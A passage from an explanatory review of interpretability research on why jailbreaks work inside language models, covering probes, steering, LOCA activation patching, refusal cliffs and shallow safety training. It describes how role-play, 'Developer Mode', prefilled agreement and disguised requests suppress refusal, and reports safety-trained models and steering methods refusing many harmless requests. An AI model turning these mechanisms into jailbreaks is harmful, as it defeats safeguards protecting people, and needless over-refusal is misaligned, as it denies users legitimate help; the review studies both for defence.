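- a small neural network with eight hidden units, which can also use combinations that a weighted sum misses;
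- a small transformer, the type of network that language models themselves use.

On new prompts from jailbreak methods seen in training, all three kinds of probe were more than 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The linear probe did about as well as the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 87%, compared with 86% for the neural network and 88% for the transformer.

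A probe could reach such scores without learning much about why jailbreaks work. On Ministral, one role-play method succeeded more than 90% of the time, while half the methods succeeded 26% of the time or less. A probe that only recognised each method and had learned how often it works would make many correct predictions. The labels were balanced over the whole dataset but not within each method, so the method is a possible confounder.

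Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn, training the probes on the rest and testing them on the missing one. Average accuracy fell to 41–64% for four of the models, depending on the model and the probe, and was 74–79% for Ministral. These averages seem to include one probe with no method held out, so the true figures are probably a little lower. They concluded that different methods exploit different features of a model, and that no universal jailbreak feature is simple enough for these probes to find.

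The drop is real, but 50% is probably the wrong baseline for judging it. Each held-out set seems to contain all 300 requests for one method, and the models refused most of them. On Gemma, even the most successful method worked only 35% of the time, so always predicting a refusal would be at least 65% accurate for every method. The linear probe averaged 47%, so it often predicted a harmful answer where the model refused. The probe may have learned nothing that transfers, or it may have learned a useful signal but set the threshold in the wrong place for the new method. Checking whether it gives higher scores to the successful prompts *within* each held-out method would help distinguish these explanations.

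Ministral may also be an exception simply because its probes had more training data, roughly 4,500 prompts compared with about 800 for Llama 3.2. Ministral answered far more jailbreaks than the other models, which left more examples for a balanced training set.

To test whether the features behind these predictions also affect the outcome, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change the model's activations. With the linear probe, they subtracted a multiple α of the probe's weights *w* from each activation *h*, giving *h* − α*w*. With the other two probes, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe predicted a refusal. They kept only settings that left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged.

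| Change to the model | Harmful requests answered, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0% |
| Linear probe | 15.2% |
| Transformer probe | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | 11.8% |
| Neural network probe | 4.8% |

Applying the same method in reverse with the neural network probe raised the figure to 41.0%, so the probe had found features that affect whether a model complies. The neural network's predictions were no better than the linear probe's, so its advantage here is the best evidence that some of those features are not simple directions.

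However, the test used 100 plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. It shows that the features matter to refusal in general, but not whether changing them would stop a jailbreak, let alone one from an unseen method. The test also didn't include a random change for comparison. This matters because in the experiment by Ball and colleagues, a random vector alone stopped between 15% and 43% of successful jailbreaks.

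### One shared mechanism or many?

Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share an underlying mechanism, while Kirch and colleagues conclude that they each exploit non-overlapping features. The experimental results may be compatible even though these conclusions conflict.

Lipton's point about contrasts applies here. Ball and colleagues compare a jailbreak with the plain request, which bears on why the model answered the jailbreak after refusing the plain version. Kirch and colleagues compare jailbreaks with one another, which bears on why some succeed and others fail. A change that all jailbreaks make could help explain the first difference without helping to explain the second.

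Both sets of results could come from the same model. Suppose, for example, that the model refuses whenever its harm signal is stronger than its tendency to answer.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Pull towards answering | Response | Response if harm signal rises by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10 | 3 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Method A, request 1 | 4 | 5 | Answer | Refusal |
| Method A, request 2 | 6 | 5 | Refusal | Refusal |
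| Method B, request 1 | 8 | 9 | Answer | Refusal |
| Method B, request 2 | 8 | 7 | Refusal | Refusal |

Methods A and B both lower the harm signal, so their jailbreak vectors would be similar, and raising the signal stops both. But a probe trained on method A would learn that prompts with a harm signal below about 5 succeed. For method B, it would predict two refusals and be wrong about one, because those two prompts differ in their pull towards answering.

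The example also shows that steering along one direction can stop every jailbreak even if some of them work by changing something else. Method B works mostly by raising the pull towards answering, yet a large enough increase in the harm signal still defeats it. The steering results alone therefore don't establish a single mechanism. The similarity between the vectors and the loss of effect when the harmfulness part is removed are better evidence for a shared component, though Ball and colleagues say that lowering harmfulness may not be the only way a jailbreak can succeed.

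Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist which their probes could not detect. A more direct test would be to take successful jailbreaks from a method excluded from a probe's training data, apply the change guided by that probe, and see whether the model refuses.

Other work supports a mixture of shared and separate parts. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a model that takes both images and text. When used as a defence, a jailbreak direction from one dataset worked almost as well on others, with attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points. Directions also transferred between categories of harm such as violence and fraud. These tests varied the requests but kept one style of image, so they show transfer to new topics rather than to new methods.

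Stopping role-play jailbreaks seems to take more than strengthening refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that strengthening the refusal direction cut the success rates of two other kinds of jailbreak to 5.0% and 16.5%, but many role-play prompts still worked. Those prompts also added a persona direction, distinct from refusal, to the activations. On Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the persona direction alone left role-play with a success rate of 79.5%, but also strengthening refusal reduced it to 17.5%. The combination was less effective on Mistral 7B, where the rate fell from 86.0% to 51.0%. Ball and colleagues' vectors did stop role-play prompts, perhaps because a jailbreak vector contains more than a change in refusal.

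### When a model registers harm and answers anyway

Several studies have found that some successful jailbreaks leave a strong harm signal, so making requests look harmless can't be the only way jailbreaks work.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines activations at two places in the prompt. Chat models wrap each message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the model's reply. The requests contained no jailbreaks and were sorted into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. At the user's last token, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the template's last token, they clustered by whether the model refused. The usual way to find a refusal direction is to compare refused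 harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which could not have separated harmfulness from refusal because the two always occur together in those groups.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to tell them apart. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction makes the model refuse without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

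A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer to the question, so counting it as a refusal makes it unclear what the direction does. The researchers replied that the direction may produce words of refusal rather than anything like a decision to decline. A similar doubt applies to Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction. They checked it by showing that it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but a pure refusal direction would do the same. In their favour, they took the direction from the end of the instruction, about where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal.

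Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed high for some types. In Qwen2, a classifier based on the harm signal still flagged 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak and found a different pattern for each.

| Successful jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
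|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns. In the second row, the refusal signal was present but the model answered anyway, which is puzzling. Both signals were also strong in the first 32 tokens of the responses to the role-play and rewritten prompts. Chua and colleagues think these signals come too late, after the prompt has already steered the model toward answering.

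In *JailbreakScope*, the broadest survey of this kind, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined seven jailbreak strategies on five Llama and Vicuna models. They trained probes to separate 200 harmful requests from harmless rewrites, such as how to steal personal information and how to protect it, and applied them to jailbreak prompts at every layer. The probes classified most as safe in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B, strategies that hide the request inside nested fiction, a writing task or encrypted code looked safe in every layer, while two others looked harmful again by the final layers. Those two still succeeded on 23% and 30% of requests, so a jailbreak can work even if it looks harmful by the final layers.

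He and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that contribute most to the choice between refusing and answering. They identified one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes towards agreement. The agreement head was more active than on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of strategy and model, although sometimes barely, which supports their claim that every strategy strengthens it. Their figures don't support their claim that every strategy also weakens the refusal head, which kept at least 98% of its usual activity in eight of the combinations. A jailbreak can apparently succeed by strengthening the push to answer while leaving the push to refuse almost unchanged, much like method B in the invented example.

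Some jailbreaks produced a refusal followed by an answer. In one example, the refusal head was active for only the first few tokens, after which the model began to help. Researchers who read only the start of the response would wrongly count it as a refusal.

### What successful jailbreaks alone would suggest

A researcher who compared only successful jailbreaks with plain requests would probably conclude that jailbreaks work by hiding harm from the model. The average drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured suggests this, as do the early-layer results in *JailbreakScope*. But both lack the obvious control, the same measurement on jailbreaks that the model refused.

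Ball and colleagues averaged the drop in the harm signal over poem prompts that succeeded. If refused poem prompts lowered the signal just as much, the drop is a side effect of asking for a poem and cannot explain why some of them worked. The probes in *JailbreakScope* have a similar weakness. They were trained on short, plain questions, so they might classify a long, peculiar prompt as safe simply because it resembles nothing in their training data. Refused jailbreaks were common, since every strategy failed on at least 55% of requests on the three Llama models.

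*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) compared role-play jailbreaks that succeeded with ones that failed. It put harmful requests inside four role-play wrappers, which lowered average refusal rates from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model, to 0–10.4%. Three models still refused enough requests to make the comparison possible. For these models, the paper measured how closely the difference between harmful and harmless requests under role-play matched the same difference without role-play. When a model answered, the match was still strong at the request itself (0.75 to 0.80) but weak where the reply begins (0.09 to 0.14). When it refused, the match at the start of the reply was roughly two to three times as strong (0.26 to 0.30).

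With role-play, the harm signal largely survives in the request, and successful and failed prompts differ at least partly in how much of it is present when the model starts to reply. The study does not call this a mechanism, since it did not identify what carries the signal from the request to the start of the reply. Most of the role-play prompts also dropped the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which could account for some of the overall fall in refusals, though less easily for differences between prompts that all dropped it.

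The opposite mistake is to conclude that the strength of the harm signal has nothing to do with whether the model complies. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement. On a small Qwen model, it got answers to 97 of 100 harmful requests. A probe scored the answered requests at 0.975 for harm, against 0.966 for the same kind of request when the model refused it without the attack. These scores cannot show whether the signal's strength affects compliance, because the attack comes after the prompt and so could not have changed the signal, and because it left almost no refusals to compare.

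Kwon then weakened the attack until the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. This time, the harm signal helped predict which requests the model refused. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. Kwon calls this moderate evidence because there were only 70 requests, and they also differed in topic and severity.

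## What must change inside the model for a successful jailbreak to fail?

Averages over many prompts can show what jailbreaks tend to do to a model, but not why one jailbreak worked. Kumar and Ahuja studied individual cases with a method called LOCA ("local, causal"). LOCA starts with a harmful request that a model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. It then looks for a small set of changes to the activations that makes the model refuse the disguised version too. This comes close to Lipton's ideal of comparing a case with itself.

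An explanation of a jailbreak can be local, covering one prompt, or global, such as the claim that "jailbreaks make requests look less harmful." Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one global explanation fits every case, partly because a disguise that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks.

### How LOCA chooses its changes

LOCA uses activation patching, copying values from the run where the model refused into the run where it answered. Each change copies the value of one sparse autoencoder feature at one token in a single layer, so that a person has some chance of interpreting it.

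The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA must first match their tokens. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 50, LOCA matches each token of the plain request with five consecutive tokens of the jailbreak. If the plain request is longer, LOCA skips some of its tokens. The chat template adds the same tokens after both prompts, and LOCA matches these one to one.

LOCA also needs a measure of how close the patched run is to a refusal. Generating a full response after every change would be slow, so it looks only at the probabilities for the first token of the response. Call these p_o for the original request and p_j for the jailbreak. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

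KL(p_o ‖ p_j) = Σ p_o(t) log [p_o(t) / p_j(t)]

The sum runs over every token *t* the model could produce, and the result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a response can open only with "I" or "Here". If the model gives "I" a probability of 90% after the plain request and 10% after the jailbreak, the divergence is about 1.76. If a change to the model raises the probability after the jailbreak to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

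Testing every possible change is impractical. One jailbreak in the paper has more than 600 tokens, and the sparse autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, which makes tens of millions of possible changes in one layer. LOCA therefore estimates the effect of each:

d(i, v) = [∇KL · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v]

Here *i* is a token in the jailbreak, *v* is the direction of a feature, h_j is the activation at that token, and h_o is the activation at the matching token of the plain request. The first bracket is the slope of the divergence as h_j moves along *v*. The second is how far the patch would move h_j in that direction. With a slope of −0.5 and a distance of 2, for example, LOCA's estimate is that the divergence will fall by 1.

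The method then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate d for every token and feature.
2. Make the change with the most negative estimate, replacing h_j with h_j + [(h_o − h_j) · v]v, where *v* has length 1.
3. Run the rest of the model to get new probabilities for the first token.
4. Recalculate the slopes, since each change can alter the effect of the next.

The estimate assumes that the divergence changes in a straight line, which is only roughly true. Across 28,000 patches on Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.81, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

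This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without looking ahead. It could miss a smaller set of changes that work only in combination, so the set it finds is small but, despite the paper's title, not necessarily minimal.

### How few changes restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from the collection Kirch and colleagues built. They paired each jailbreak with its plain request and kept only pairs where the HarmBench classifier labeled the response to the jailbreak harmful and the response to the plain request harmless. They then allowed up to 20 changes.

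| Model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which 140 tested | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | Around layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | Around layer 22 | 10 |

At layer 7 of Llama, LOCA restored refusal in every case, judged by the first token of the response. By comparison, the usual way of steering towards refusal changes the activations at every token of the prompt. A figure caption in the paper gives the number of requests as 50 for the Llama and Gemma 3 results, which doesn't match the text.

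Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) searched an early layer of Gemma 2 2B for features that would most increase the refusal direction later in the model, using three harmless prompts written to be near the border of refusal. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top feature concerned sexual content, and strengthening it made the model refuse. This shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but the experiment included no jailbreak, so it can't show whether the feature explains one.

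In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) picked the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then ranked these features by their estimated effect on the first token and kept the top 20.

Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both methods to a task that neither was designed for, so the wide margin is partly due to the choice of task. Their ablation, which removes parts of LOCA to see what each contributes, is a fairer test. One reduced version averages the slope over all tokens and ranks the changes once, as the earlier methods do. Another uses a separate slope for each token but still ranks the changes only once. On Gemma 2, the full method beat both reduced versions on every measure.

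Suppose that strengthening a feature promotes refusal at the word "poison" but discourages it at a nearby comma. The slope averaged across tokens may be close to zero, and a method that relies on it will ignore the feature. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that adding up slopes across tokens may hide effects like this. Ranking changes only once causes a different problem. If the five best changes all restore the same signal, the last four may add almost nothing after the first, but a method with a fixed ranking will still make all five.

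The location of the changes also depends on the layer. At layer 3 of Llama, most were at tokens in the user's request. By layer 15, they had shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens just before the reply. This fits the idea that the model computes whether to refuse from the words of the request, then moves the result to the end of the prompt.

### One jailbreak, two explanations

In one case Kumar and Ahuja describe, a prompt got Llama 3.1 8B to answer a request for illegal instructions by telling it that it was in "Developer Mode". Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. The first strengthened a feature that is active just before the reply when a user has made a harmful request, and reduced the divergence to 0.77. The second weakened a feature at a punctuation mark that is active after requests to write code, and reduced the divergence to 0.04. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that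 the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble harmless coding.

At layer 3, making the same jailbreak fail took five changes, which are much harder to interpret. The first weakened a feature that is active on generic text with no clear pattern. Others weakened features associated with newsletters, website cookies and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change finally made the model refuse, even though it strengthened a feature that is active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misunderstood that feature.

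The paper interprets the first change as a sign that the model treated fabricating information as harmless, because the change occurred at part of the word "fabricating" in the prompt. That seems a lot to infer from a feature with no clear pattern. The changes at layer 3 may be as effective as those at layer 11, but they explain little because nobody can interpret them.

### What the first token misses

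LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the first token of the response matches that of the original refusal. Some jailbroken responses pass this test before any patching. One prompt in the paper made the model begin with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then give a second, harmful answer. Another asked for several pieces of writing, the first headed with the Roman numeral "I", the same token that opens many refusals. In these cases the divergence is already small, so LOCA has little to reduce.

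The responses to the plain request and the successful jailbreak began with the same word in 10.0% of 1,018 Llama pairs and 5.5% of 1,504 Gemma 2 pairs. Most of these matching pairs came from a few types of jailbreak, so a researcher could exclude those types in advance.

Kumar and Ahuja checked full responses by applying all 20 changes to 50 Llama jailbreaks and scoring the results with the HarmBench classifier. LOCA prevented more harmful responses than either earlier method at every layer. However, the figure of six to eight changes is based only on the first token, and preventing a full harmful answer might take more.

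### Enough to restore refusal, but is it why the jailbreak worked?

A change can restore refusal without reversing what made the jailbreak succeed. For example, a model might have two signals of harm, A and B. Both are present for a plain request, and a jailbreak removes both.

| | Model refuses if either signal is present | Model refuses only if both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Refusal | Refusal |
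| Jailbreak | Answer | Answer |
| Jailbreak with A restored | Refusal | Answer |
| Plain request with A removed | Refusal | Answer |

In the left-hand column, restoring A is enough to stop the jailbreak, but removing A alone would not have made the jailbreak work. In the right-hand column, restoring A alone does not stop the jailbreak, although removing it would have been enough to get an answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses this kind of example to show that patching in each direction tests something different. Copying activations from the refused run into the answered run tests what is sufficient to restore refusal, while copying the other way tests what is necessary to maintain it.

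LOCA copies only from the refused run. The reverse test would be to give the plain request the jailbreak's values for the same few features and check whether the model then answers. This test is worth running because *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when several parts of a network carry the same signal, patching any one of them can flip the output even if the network doesn't need that part.

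There may also be several equally good sets of changes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that crashes on a track full of obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that would cause the crash without the others, but not if any obstacle in the set were removed. One crash can have more than one such set. In the left-hand column above, restoring A and restoring B are each a complete explanation in this sense, and LOCA would report whichever lowered the divergence more.

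LOCA has an advantage over steering because it copies values that occurred in the refused run instead of pushing a feature to an arbitrary strength. But a plain request and a long role-play prompt differ in many ways unrelated to refusal, and a patch may not restore anything specific to the request. LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two prompts at random. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry some general safety signal, so that copying from almost any of them works.

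If so, activations from an unrelated harmful request might work too. LOCA needs to be tested with such activations as a control before anyone treats its changes as specific to one request.

Patching only one direction can mislead in a subtler way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that it can activate a pathway that neither run was using. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, while the second can cause a refusal but is zero in both. The refused run is at (2, 0) and the answered run at (0, 0). Copying the refused run's value along the diagonal between the two axes moves the answered run to (1, 1). The model may then refuse because the second coordinate is 1, although it was 0 in both runs.

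*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real example from that work, in which patching one direction reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole component had little effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. LOCA makes its changes there, and it has to choose from a fixed list of features, which probably lowers its chance of finding such a direction by accident.

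The changes might just make the model more inclined to refuse anything. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) controlled for this in a study of prompt injection, where an attacker tries to override a model's instructions. It replaced activations from runs where the attack worked with the average from runs where the model resisted. This changed the outcome much more often than inserting activations from harmless prompts or other successful attacks, or random noise of the same size. LOCA's comparison with other methods is a similar control, since 20 less carefully chosen changes usually failed.

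Those controls show that the choice of change matters, but not that the model would still answer harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four steering methods by pairing each successful jailbreak with 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that had a similar structure or similar alarming words. Some methods that stopped the harmful variants also made the models refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when a general knowledge score barely changed. A natural test for LOCA would be to put a harmless request in the same "Developer Mode" prompt and make the same two changes. If the model refused that request too, the changes would reveal little about how it recognises harm.

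### From one jailbreak to many

Small local explanations don't by themselves show that different jailbreaks work in different ways, because six changes for one prompt and six for another could involve the same features. Kumar and Ahuja report where their changes occur but not how often the same features recur, so the LOCA results don't yet resolve the dispute over whether jailbreaks share a mechanism.

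A defence that used the same kind of pairs but applied one correction to every prompt needed more features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared features on the words of a harmful request alone with features on the same words inside a jailbreak, over 2,020 pairs. It selected the features that shifted consistently and reversed their average shift for every prompt. Effective protection often took tens to hundreds of features. This could be because jailbreaks differ, or because an average shift fits each prompt less well than values copied from that prompt's own plain version.

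Matching tokens mattered here, unlike in LOCA. Without token matching, the defence on Llama 3.1 8B gave a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness. LOCA's tests measure only whether refusal returns, so they could not have detected a loss of usefulness from random matching.

LOCA's pairs also leave out jailbreaks that the model refused. Yeo and colleagues included them in an experiment separate from the method that Kumar and Ahuja tested. They took harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, had another model rewrite them plainly, and kept pairs in which the plain version was refused. They measured how much weaker certain features were in the disguised version than in the plain one.

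| Drop from plain to disguised version | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 18% |
| Refusal features, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features, Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 30% |
| Harm features, Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 5% |

The large gap for refusal features is of limited use in explaining why a jailbreak worked. These features are most active on the template tokens just before the reply, so a drop there shows little more than that the model did not refuse. Yeo and colleagues also found that suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half in both models, so a weaker harm signal may be part of the reason some disguises worked in Gemma. In Llama, the harm features barely changed even when the jailbreak succeeded, so something else probably weakened the refusal features.

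## Why does safety training work on one model and not on another?

Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests with plain ones and found that the successful disguises weakened the harm features far more in Gemma than in Llama. Explaining this difference requires comparing models, or better still, copies of one model that were trained differently, because comparing prompts within one model can't explain it.

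### The first few words

The best-known explanation for why refusal training fails is that its effects are shallow. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. This helps explain why a model that refuses when it generates its own opening may comply when an attacker starts the response with a few words of agreement. Training that affected tokens further into the response made models more robust against some common attacks.

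Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training might have this effect. Once a response has begun "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training tends to carry on refusing, so it has little to learn from the later words of a refusal. In standard fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token, so the push is 0.95 when *p* is 5% but only 0.01 when *p* is 99%.

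Their proof assumes that *p* gets close to 1 after the first few tokens. When they measured it in two Llama models, it rose sharply after the opening but then levelled off. They argue that even a value around 0.5 is high, because many other words could continue a refusal equally well. But a *p* of 0.5 still leaves a push of 0.5, so later tokens would get less training than early ones but still a substantial amount, and much of it might go into the exact wording. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* similarly describes a learning signal that fades along the response and leaves the later positions incompletely trained.

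The depth of the effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average reduction was 3.3 for standard training and 9.0 for staged training. If these are natural logarithms, standard training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,100 times less likely. So even standard training affected tokens well beyond the opening words. The staged models also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening of the response, as the shallow account predicts.

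*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that, on safety prompts, its training shifted a reasoning model's token probabilities throughout its chain of thought and the answer that follows. On general prompts, it shifted them very little. The paper measures these shifts with KL divergence, which gives the size of a shift but not whether it is towards refusal.

### A signal that drops just before the answer

In a reasoning model, the first tokens begin the reasoning, so the shallow account doesn't directly apply. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied ten open reasoning models, some much safer than others, and used a probe to track signs of refusal through the reasoning.

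The probe takes the activation *h* at a token and computes a refusal score, σ(w·h + b), where *w* and *b* are learned and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Yin and colleagues trained it on 256 examples, including both refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones. It was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then ran it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

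In the less safe models, the score rose gradually, stayed high for much of the reasoning, and fell sharply at the last few tokens. These tokens are a fixed template that closes the reasoning before the response begins. Yin and colleagues call this drop a refusal cliff. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose at the end. Before the cliff, the less safe models scored about as high as safer models from the same family.

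Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse, which something later suppresses. Their probe can't quite establish this, because they trained it on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The usual refusal direction comes from the same comparison, and it mixes harm with refusal for the same reason. A high score in the middle of the reasoning may mean only that the model recognizes the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that activations just before a reply reflect whether the model will refuse, so a low score there may show little more than that the model is about to answer. Training the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would help separate an intention to refuse from recognition of harm. Either way, the models' failures don't seem to come from missing the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that activations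 can indicate harm deep into a response, most clearly at template tokens.

Yin and colleagues found causal evidence that some attention heads reduce refusal. They isolated each head's output at the cliff and passed it through the probe, and a small share of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Silencing 3% of heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%, and silencing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. The team did not generate responses with 10% silenced, because removing that many heads can make the text incoherent. Both tests of the responses used harmful requests, so they don't show whether the altered models would also refuse harmless ones. Yin and colleagues add that a head may serve several purposes and that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head.

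They therefore propose repairing the model by using the cliff to choose training examples. For each harmful request, they measure how far the refusal score falls from its earlier peak to the end of the reasoning, then fine-tune the model on the requests with the largest drops. The table shows how often two small DeepSeek models gave harmful responses after training on different selections from a set of about 40,000 examples.

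| Training examples | Number | Plain requests, 8B model | Plain requests, 7B model | Jailbreaks, 8B model | Jailbreaks, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | About 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | About 21,600 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by an AI judge | About 5,600 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by the cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

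Training on the 700 examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set, and the models lost slightly less general knowledge. But the two sets differ in size as well as in how Yin and colleagues chose them. A fairer comparison would use 700 examples chosen at random. If those worked as well, the result would show that these models need little safety training, and the cliff would not explain it.

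### Where the reasoning settles the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the decision to refuse or comply in the text of the reasoning instead. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought, then five responses from each chain. An AI judge scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

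In all four models, scores varied less among responses that followed the same chain of reasoning than among responses that followed different chains. If the reasoning had no influence, both groups would vary about equally. For some requests, fixing the chain reduced the standard deviation from about 0.5 to about 0, because some chains always led to a refusal and others always to an answer.

Part of the average fall is an artefact, because a set of five responses tends to vary less than a set of 25. If every response were a coin flip between 0 and 1, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.49 over all 25 responses and 0.43 within the groups of five. This artefact is unlikely to explain the extreme cases, because coin flips would make all five groups unanimous only about once in a million requests. The comparison is also close to a randomised experiment, because the chains came from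 the same model and prompt and differed only through random sampling.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how early in a model's chain of reasoning the outcome is settled. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. They used 32 requests per model where the chain seemed to decide the outcome. In a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that larger model's output), the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome settled more gradually.

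Small differences in the first sentence could greatly change how far a model complied. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama complied almost fully (0.98 on average over 15 attempts) after an opening that began with "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, but refused every time after one that noted "someone is asking me" how to do it. A Qwen model distilled from the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences. Treating the question as somebody else's request does not seem to fully explain the refusals, because a third opening that also began by "trying to figure out" the answer scored only 0.18 on Llama and 0.58 on Qwen.

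The distilled Llama appears in both studies, which seem to disagree about it. The probe puts the change at the end of the reasoning, whereas resampling often puts it in the first sentence. Both could be right. An opening sentence may settle the outcome by leading to a line of reasoning that ends in compliance, and the probe may show only where the result reaches the tokens just before the response. This would also fit another of Yin and colleagues' findings, that cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. Resampling lets the model finish the reasoning that its first sentence set off, and cutting it short does not. (Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose their 32 requests because the outcomes were mixed, so these may not be typical.)

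The difference between the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B is harder to explain. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation without actually deliberating. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, and OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety rules, while the distilled model had no documented safety training of its own.

### Two versions that look equally safe

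Applying two kinds of safety training separately to the same model removes most of these differences. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) tested a Qwen 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of it with extra safety training, one using SafePATH and the other STAR-1. The text stated a harmful request outright in one condition, while in the others the model had to infer the same aim by combining pieces of information.

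| Version | Safe when the aim is stated | Safe when the aim must be inferred | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

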